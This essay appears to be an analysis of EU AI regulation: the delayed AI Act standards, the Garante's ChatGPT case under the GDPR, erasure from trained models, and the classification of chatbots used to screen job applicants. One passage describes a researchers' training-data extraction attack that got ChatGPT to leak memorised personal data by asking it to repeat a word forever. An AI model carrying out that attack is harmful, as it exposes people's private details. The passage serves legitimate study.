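| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 |

The Commission has not asked for any standards for general-purpose models, whose providers rely on a Code of Practice instead.

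### The new dates for high-risk systems

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Parliament and the Council said they postponed the rules because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce them. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the earlier start was worth.

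The delay was not legally necessary, since following a standard is voluntary and a company can work out for itself how to meet the Act's requirements. But without standards, a small firm would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and then defend the guess to an authority that did not yet exist in some countries. The lack of standards also affects providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, who may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must pay a notified body to do it.

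Providers of the other listed systems may assess their own products even if no standards exist, which is a departure from older product law. A company that sells exam-marking software may do so, for example, whereas a toymaker may assess its own toys only if it has followed standards, which give it something definite to check against.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start to apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed dates. This gives companies certainty, and it means that the start date of an EU law does not depend on how fast two private organisations work. However, the rules on accuracy and human oversight will apply in December 2027 even if the standards for them are still drafts.

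The postponement will also affect systems sold long after the new dates. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that selling one unit before the rules apply is enough to exempt later units of the same system. If a provider lawfully sells a single copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Every month of delay therefore increases the number of exempt systems, although software is more likely than a lift to change significantly and lose its exemption.

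### Common specifications

Lawmakers foresaw that standards might not arrive. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this only if it has requested a standard and no standards body accepts the request, the body misses the deadline, or the result departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard listed in the Official Journal and none likely to be listed within a reasonable time.

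Common specifications are harder to depart from than standards, because a provider that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later publishes the reference of a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications or the parts that overlap, so the drafters evidently saw them as a stopgap.

After August 2025 the Commission had a good case for using this power to write specifications itself, as CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines. In February 2026 it wrote that it had no plans to do so. It preferred to support the committee, perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Its reluctance is understandable, because it had found only a dozen officials to comment on the draft standards and would have had to resolve the same hard questions with fewer specialists.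 But officials would at least have been publicly accountable for specifications they wrote, whereas the Act's critics doubt that anyone is accountable for the standards.

### Whether a private standard is law

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies. Few people objected to this when their standards covered only technical matters such as the strength of a toy's seams. But rule-making under the AI Act touches on privacy, discrimination and access to public services, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation.

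In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal, even though a private body had written it. The case arose after James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, put crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the rock swelled and damaged the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for aggregates, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's judges could interpret it. The Court reasoned that such a standard forms part of EU law because following it has legal effects, and because the Commission starts and monitors its development under requirements that legislators have set. The Court did not make the standard binding on the builder's contract, which remained a matter for Irish law.

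If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it, but standards bodies earn part of their income by selling copies. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused on copyright grounds, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, and it concerns requests for documents the Commission holds.

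The European Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards once they are part of EU law, so anyone can ask it for EN 18286. The Commission refuses to apply this to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. A draft gives no presumption of conformity, so it has no legal effects, and in the Commission's view releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

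This is a fair reading of the two judgments, but it leaves out the stage when people can still influence the result. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Otherwise, the standards bodies' rules restrict working documents to participants. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates to open up the process, tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

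### What a standard on bias would have to decide

In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the main European consumer federation, proposes that the EU forbid using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. A technical committee might be the wrong body to define them.

A bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50 of every 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the software catches 80% of future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would have defaulted. But applicants who would have repaid are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The software flags 50 people in group A, including 10 of the 50 who would have repaid (20%), and 20 people in group B, including 4 of the 80 who would have repaid (5%).

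Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless it makes prediction nearly perfect, because the conflict comes from the difference in default rates. If the bank equalises wrongful refusals, a flag will indicate a different likelihood of default in each group, or the software will catch a smaller share of defaulters in one of them. Choosing which of these inequalities to accept is a moral judgement. In discrimination cases, European judges ask whether a company had a legitimate aim and whether its means were proportionate, and the answers can differ between a mortgage and a university place.

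A standards committee could pick one measure for every lender, which would settle a political question without a vote. It could instead tell providers to choose a measure, give reasons and keep a record. That would respect the checklist's warning against interpreting the law, but providers would then gain the presumption of conformity for good paperwork. Defenders of standards reply that without one, each provider makes the same choice alone and with less scrutiny. This seems right but incomplete. Legislators are more at fault, because they could have set the principles themselves, so BEUC also asks for product laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation.

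### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 is the CEN and CENELEC committee writing the AI standards. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported that 55% of 143 committee members came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. Critics could reasonably question the sample, because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members with their employers. Their platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the group had to trace affiliations by other means. The count also covers membership at one point in time, which reveals little about who attends meetings or drafts the text.

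The European Commission relies on a different figure, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to the experts in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because answering was voluntary and some of the "independents" may be self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted on the business side. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

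The Commission also argues that industry should be prominent, because translating legal requirements into technical ones takes engineers who have built such systems, and because companies will be the main users of the standards. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission would not apply this rule to the people writing the standards, since it would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but a weak reason not to publish participants' employers, which would exclude nobody.

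Four organisations that the EU recognises as representing wider interests follow the committee's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS has mostly watched. The EU pays each organisation an average of between €366,000 a year (the unions) and €1.65 million a year (Small Business Standards) for its work on standards in all fields, from toys to cement. Only the national standards bodies, not these four organisations, can vote on the final text. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that such groups still struggle with slow procedures, costs and a lack of expertise.

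### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working papers. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it takes its duty to monitor seriously. Seven of its officials sit in JTC 21 as observers and do no drafting, and the standards bodies must report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission also insisted that the content of the standards is a matter for private organisations, and that it may not interfere on technical substance once the legal requirements are met. CEN and CENELEC added that they had done more than usual to inform the public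 about AI, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the unions' newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

European Ombudsman Anjinho was not fully satisfied. Her letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards but not on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission therefore went beyond the case law in its confidence that the public interest could not extend to these papers.

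The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho nonetheless encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make the bodies' procedures more open, and suggested several ways to do so. She announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

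The Ombudsman thus did not uphold the complainant's charge but gave some support to its proposed remedy. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, but the Commission can act on them because it writes the standardisation requests and helps to fund the system. Its AI request already requires reports on participation, and its next request could require the publication of minutes.

### Standards without an accident record

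Openness would not have made the drafts much easier to write, because the committee also lacks the kind of evidence on which product standards depend. The toy cylinder shows how that evidence builds up. It is 31.7 millimetres wide, roughly the size of a small child's fully open throat, and regulators adopted it after children had choked on smaller objects. Some balls that were too large for the cylinder still killed children, because a sphere can seal the airway completely, so regulators set a separate limit of 44.5 millimetres for small balls. Each limit is based on a series of deaths and investigations, and both work across the EU because children's throats are the same size in every country.

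Little of this exists for most of the AI Act's listed uses. When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant rarely finds out, and there is no equivalent of a coroner's inquiry. Test results also generalise poorly. A system that marks essays accurately in one country's schools may do worse with another curriculum or with pupils writing in their second language, and its behaviour may change after an update.

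Face recognition is the main exception. The American standards agency NIST has tested it repeatedly since 2000 on large collections of photographs, using the same measures for every supplier. In 2019 it found that many programs produced false matches ten to a hundred times as often for some demographic groups as for others. A committee could base a standard on results like these.

The Act was supposed to create such a record elsewhere by requiring providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. But the standards are late, partly for lack of experience, and lawmakers responded by using the Omnibus to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. As a result, the reports that would supply that experience will not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

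Standards have been late for other products too. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices began to apply in May 2021, and the Commission published the first references to harmonised standards under it that July. In the meantime, device makers could rely on decades of earlier standards for things like sterilisation and electrical safety, but AI providers have no such standards to fall back on. It was therefore doubtful that AI met the Council's 1985 condition that standards bodies be able to cover the field now or soon. In 2021 the Commission had defended self-assessment on the grounds that expertise in auditing AI was scarce, but it did not conclude that people able to write the standards would be scarce too.

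## ChatGPT under the GDPR

Data protection authorities could apply the GDPR to AI without waiting for technical standards. On 30 March 2023, almost eight weeks before the Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The resulting dispute over ChatGPT lasted three years and involved most of the GDPR's main rules.

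### The order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press and opened an investigation that soon extended well beyond the fault itself.

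In its emergency order, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. The GDPR allows personal data to be processed only on one of six grounds, such as consent or a contract. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

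OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and offering to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining the training to everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never opened ChatGPT, and give them online tools to object to the training and correct false information about themselves. If correction was technically impossible, it had to erase the data.

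OpenAI also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. Legitimate interest lets an organisation use people's data without their consent, unless their interests outweigh its own. OpenAI had to let users opt out of training and make them state their age before getting access. It had more time to meet the remaining conditions, which were to submit a plan for verifying users' ages and to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

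On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions, and the Garante let ChatGPT return. But on correcting inaccurate data, OpenAI had written only that it was still researching the problem and that people could send requests by email or through a form.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation, and in December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides the fine into three parts. OpenAI was fined €9 million for the missing legal basis, the poor information and the lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for running the earlier publicity campaign without agreeing its content with the Garante. The remaining €320,000 was for reporting the leak to the Irish authority and not to the Italian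 one.

The finding on legal basis was also narrow. The Garante decided that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because the first draft of its assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The Garante did not find that OpenAI lacked a valid basis. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had been a research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered the chatbot. The Garante answered that a company that offers a free, easy-to-use service online worldwide intends to offer it to Europeans too.

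The Garante sent two harder questions to Ireland's data protection authority: whether legitimate interest can justify the training at all, and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people break the accuracy rule. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with its main base in an EU country deals chiefly with the authority in that country, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had taken over its European service on 15 February 2024. The Garante kept only the breaches it considered complete by that date.

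OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled all of it. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case once OpenAI had its establishment in Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the national authorities sit, and found nothing in it that exempted completed breaches. Such an exemption would require an authority to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew whether it could hear the case. Having settled this point, Colla did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds, so she did not decide whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully.

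### Stating a purpose for training

OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2023 listed purposes such as to "improve" its services and to "conduct research". The Garante found that an ordinary reader would not take improving a service to mean training a generative model. It treated this as a failure to inform people and never charged OpenAI with breaking the purpose limitation rule. Not bringing that charge may have been prudent, because it is hard to say what OpenAI should have written.

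OpenAI did not know in advance what people would use ChatGPT for. It told the Garante that it had not planned a major consumer service, but it launched a paid version two months after the release. By March 2023, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. More than 99% of the text for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI had collected this text before it released ChatGPT, and most of the people who wrote it had done so for unrelated reasons, such as asking about a rash on a forum.

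France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has proposed a way around the problem in its guidance on AI. A developer does not have to foresee every use, but it must state the type of model and the functions that are technically feasible. The CNIL considers "developing a generative AI model" too vague, but it accepts a description such as a large language model that can answer questions, draft and correct text, and translate.

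Defining the purpose this broadly is workable, but it does little to limit what data a company can collect. A gym that collects data to send bills has no reason to ask about its members' illnesses, whereas a model that has to answer questions on any subject can use almost any text, including text about illnesses. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needs it to learn how language works and to respond to users. It did leave out websites that hold large amounts of personal data, so the rule on collecting only necessary data had some effect. But OpenAI decided how much to leave out, and the stated purpose would have given a regulator little basis for challenging that decision.

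Developers can also argue that training is a statistical use, and so compatible with the data's original purpose. The argument has some merit, since training does extract statistical patterns from text. However, according to the GDPR's preamble, the result of a statistical use is no longer personal data, and nobody uses it for decisions about a particular person. Unlike a census table, a chatbot that can answer questions about a named individual may not meet these conditions.

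### False statements about a person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian campaign group founded by the privacy lawyer Max Schrems, complained on his behalf to the data protection authority in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

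OpenAI probably had no record of a murder to find and correct. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation, and its training data may contain very little about a private person. A fluent answer then has to come from patterns in text about other people. The answer about Holmen could therefore be false even if every document OpenAI collected about him was true.

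The vague purpose of the processing also makes it unclear how accurate the data must be. A task force of the European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that OpenAI processes the data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to give accurate information, but that users will probably take the answers as accurate. It said OpenAI must therefore warn users, but that a warning does not release it from the accuracy rule. This seems right, since a newspaper could not falsely report that someone was convicted of murder and rely on a note that its articles may contain mistakes.

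OpenAI pointed out to the Garante that ChatGPT had shown such a warning since its release, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models invented answers less often than those of its main competitors. A low rate helps users in general, but it does little for Holmen, because each person has an individual right to correction.

When someone reports an error, OpenAI first tries to correct it with further training. If that does not work, it blocks the person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. An earlier complaint by noyb, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could not block it without also blocking everything else about the complainant.

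Some filters are even cruder and block a person's name altogether. In December 2024 the technology site Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it had to print one of several names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Guido Scorza, one of the four members of the Garante who had decided on the fine a month earlier. Such a filter blocks true statements as well as false ones, and it affects everyone else with the same name.

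### Erasing data from a trained model

Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Each document changes many weights slightly, and each weight reflects a very large number of documents, so the model has no separate record of a document to delete. OpenAI told the Garante that its model is not a database, and that data should count as "dematerialised" once the company has split it into the short units used for training. When OpenAI grants an erasure request, it keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training data for future models, but does not alter the current model.

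Training can preserve documents better than OpenAI's description suggests. In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that they had asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and printed passages from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages word for word, some containing real people's contact details. Most of the training text did not come out this way, but the experiment disproves the claim that models retain no personal data.

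The certain remedy is to retrain the model without the data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so no company will retrain a model for one person. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The results have been uneven. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that the models still kept on average 21% of the information they should have lost. After the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

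Developers replace their models often, so if OpenAI does filter a person's data out of the next training run, that person gets something close to erasure after a delay, at least for information that is not repeated on other websites. This does not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### What the Board decided in Opinion 28/2024

Hamburg's data protection authority drew the opposite conclusion from the nature of weights, arguing in July 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data. It said people could therefore demand erasure from a company's records and a chatbot's answers, but not from the model itself. The Irish authority, which by then was responsible for most of the large developers, asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, three days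 before the Garante announced its fine.

The Board rejected the idea that a model is anonymous by nature. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data directly from the model or that a user could obtain it through questions, on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and Carlini attacked would probably have failed this test. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document why, for example with the results of its own attacks on the model.

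If a model is not anonymous, the developer needs a legal basis for training and running it. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can serve, subject to a three-step test:

1. The developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board gave a chatbot that assists users as an example.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. If the developer could reach its goal with less personal data, or with none, it must do so.
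3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's. It matters here whether they could reasonably expect the use, given where the data came from and whether they knew it was online. Safeguards count in the developer's favour, such as an opt-out that people can use without giving reasons.

The test sets a procedure but does not determine the outcome. Most people who wrote on the web before 2022 could not have expected their text to train a chatbot, which counts against the developer, but the harm to each of them is usually small, which counts in its favour. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne weighed such points and refused a consumer organisation an injunction to stop Meta from training on its adult users' public posts. The court considered that Meta could not reach its goal as effectively by milder means, and noted that users could object.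 The ruling was urgent and followed only a brief examination. It also concerned users whom Meta could notify directly, whereas OpenAI had no such contact with the authors of the pages in Common Crawl.

The Board also addressed models that a developer trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model and the developer goes on to use it, the authority must judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, that company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, and in particular whether an authority or court has already found a breach. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the original breach does not make later use unlawful.

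Developers therefore have a strong reason to remove personal data from their models, but a developer that trained a model unlawfully can still profit from it. Authorities can fine the developer for the breach or order it to delete the unlawful data. If that is not enough, they can order it to delete the whole model, provided this is proportionate. To check whether a model was trained lawfully, a small firm that builds a customer service tool on it can do little more than read the developer's documents and search for rulings. Since the judgment in Rome, a search for rulings on ChatGPT would turn up an annulled decision.

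The Board did not address several matters, including the rule on reusing data for a compatible purpose and the stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Training text from the open web contains a lot of personal data that was published for other purposes, and a lot of sensitive data.

### Whether the GDPR worked

The GDPR did let a regulator act quickly. The Garante intervened ten days after the leak, and OpenAI changed its service within a month. It gave non-users a way to object to training on their data, which OpenAI admits it had not offered before. Because the GDPR applies to any processing of personal data, the Garante did not have to establish what ChatGPT was for or whether it appeared on a list of high-risk uses. EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025.

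The Garante has acted quickly more than once. In early 2025, it limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which people had downloaded millions of times within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). Later that year, it fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million.

In 2023 OpenAI had to add notices, forms and an age question, but the model stayed as it was. The Garante raised the problem of false statements in its first order, but by the end of 2024 it had passed the problem to another authority without deciding it. The fine against OpenAI did not last either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The subtitle leaves out the Replika fine but fairly describes what happened to the case against ChatGPT.

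ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the judgment a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true for the Garante, but the Irish authority can still decide the questions it received. A company from outside the EU now has a reason to open a European office while it is under investigation, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) treats the case as an example of this tactic. The dates only partly support that view, because OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, before the Garante's order, and said it had been planning to do so before the leak.

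The annulment is also weak evidence about whether data protection rules suit general-purpose models, because the one-stop shop would have caused the same trouble in a case about an ordinary customer list. The authorities' enforcement of the substantive rules is better evidence. They had some success enforcing the duties to inform people, keep records of decisions and protect children, which work the same way whatever the technology. They made much less progress on accuracy, correction and erasure, which are hard to apply to a trained model. Purpose limitation falls in between, because a developer can comply by describing the model, but the description protects people very little.

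### The proposed amendments

The Commission's November 2025 package, which led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, also proposed amendments to the GDPR that are not yet law. A new article would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI, with safeguards such as an unconditional right to object. Another amendment would create an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite the developer's efforts to keep them out.

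The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text keeps the AI article. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that providers already rely on legitimate interest for training, and that the article would settle a disputed legal point. The Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition would remove more models and training sets from the GDPR's scope.

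The Council's position creates "massive loopholes for AI", according to noyb's *AI* (2026), and other critics describe the article on AI training as a blanket permission. "Blanket permission" goes a little far, because a developer relying on legitimate interest must still show necessity and weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. However, an authority would find it harder to rule against a developer on either point once lawmakers had named AI training as something legitimate interest can cover.

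In early October, the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) and must then negotiate with the Council. Until they agree, the GDPR of 2016 and the Board's opinion continue to apply.

The Commission's proposal left the rules on accuracy, correction and erasure unchanged. It would give someone in Holmen's position a firmer right to keep his data out of the next model, but no better way to correct what the current model produces about him.

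## A general-purpose assistant used to screen job applicants

The Garante could act against ChatGPT without deciding what the chatbot was for, but the AI Act's high-risk rules apply only to a system with a listed purpose.

Suppose a firm with 60 employees advertises for a bookkeeper and gets 200 applications. A recruiter pastes the CVs and the job advertisement into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. The firm interviews those ten and rejects the rest. From December 2027, a company that sells software for this one task will have to manage the software's risks, document it, test its accuracy and assess its conformity with the AI Act before the first sale. For the chatbot, these duties could fall on its supplier or on the firm.

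The task itself is on the Act's high-risk list, which covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies if its output appreciably influences the decision, for example by producing a shortlist. A recruiter who has the last word does not change the classification. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and scoring applicants' suitability from their CVs is profiling.

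Other requests to the same chatbot are classified differently. In the Commission's examples, a tool that helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy is outside the list because the employer does not control it. A tool that writes a job description is exempt if the recruiter chooses the qualifications, but high-risk if the tool works them out itself. A recruiter could therefore move from the exempt use to the high-risk one by leaving the qualifications out of the request.

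### Purpose, misuse and a change of purpose

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

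Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse when they manage risks. Other providers have no such duty, so a system does not become high-risk just because its misuse is foreseeable. Toy law is stricter because its rule on foreseeable behaviour applies to every toymaker.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a system already on the market if it modifies the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. The original supplier then stops being the provider of that specific system.

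These provisions fit together badly when the customer only types a request. If a chatbot's purpose is what the supplier states, it is odd to say that a recruiter can modify it with a prompt. A lawyer could argue that the recruiter merely misused the chatbot. In that case the chatbot would not be high-risk, the recruiter's firm would not be its provider, and nobody would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

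Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues instead that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely count as a modification and make the deployer the provider. Article 25 gives this view some support, because it names deployers among those who can become providers, and deployers use systems without selling them. The argument is weaker for a single request, which looks like misuse, than for a saved set of instructions that every recruiter in the firm uses for every vacancy, which looks much more like a new purpose.

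The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises a request from CDT Europe, a digital rights group, to clarify when deployers take on providers' responsibilities by changing an AI system's purpose.

### What the draft guidelines decide

The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The Commission published a draft on 19 May and closed the consultation on 23 July, but had not issued a final version by the start of December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still carry weight, because the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise some AI systems (*Article 75*, as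 amended, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Paragraph 12 of the draft covers general-purpose systems whose suppliers' materials present them as broadly usable and do not consistently limit them or exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission would treat the intended purpose of such a system as including those uses, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", so the system would be high-risk. Ruling out such uses in the terms of service would not help a supplier whose examples or product positioning promote them. The supplier must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

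The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden. But it thinks paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and that suppliers may find this presumption hard to rebut.

*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups objected during the consultation that the draft could put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. BSA, a software trade association, makes this complaint most fully in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). BSA argues that no supplier can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, so paragraph 12 would classify systems by capability rather than purpose. It wants the Commission to delete the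 words about feasible and foreseeable uses and leave the matter to Article 25, which already makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible.

BSA has a point about the wording. Foreseeability is part of the definition of misuse, and the Commission says two paragraphs earlier that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The Act's structure also separates the two ideas. European Parliament Research describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

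An older case about medical devices also favours BSA. BioSemi sold equipment that records brain activity and said it was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that the equipment needed a CE mark as a medical device, since it could be used for diagnosis. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a maker does not have to certify a product as a medical device if it did not intend the product for medical use.

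However, BioSemi had told buyers what its equipment was not for. A supplier that advertises an assistant for any task at work sets no such limit, and it is reasonable to take "any task" literally. The 2024 text of *Article 75* gives this reading some support. It referred to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, and set out what national authorities should do if they suspected that such a system broke the rules. This would make little sense if general-purpose systems could never have high-risk duties of their own. Paragraph 12 would be easier to defend if the Commission based it entirely on how suppliers present their systems and dropped the reference to foreseeable uses.

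A member of the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the Act, also defends the paragraph. *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, a post by abeldantas, argues in reply to industry that suppliers can exclude uses when they want to, since they already train chatbots to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. On this view, a supplier can meet the high-risk rules for the relevant uses, meet them for the whole system, or build a version that really excludes those uses.

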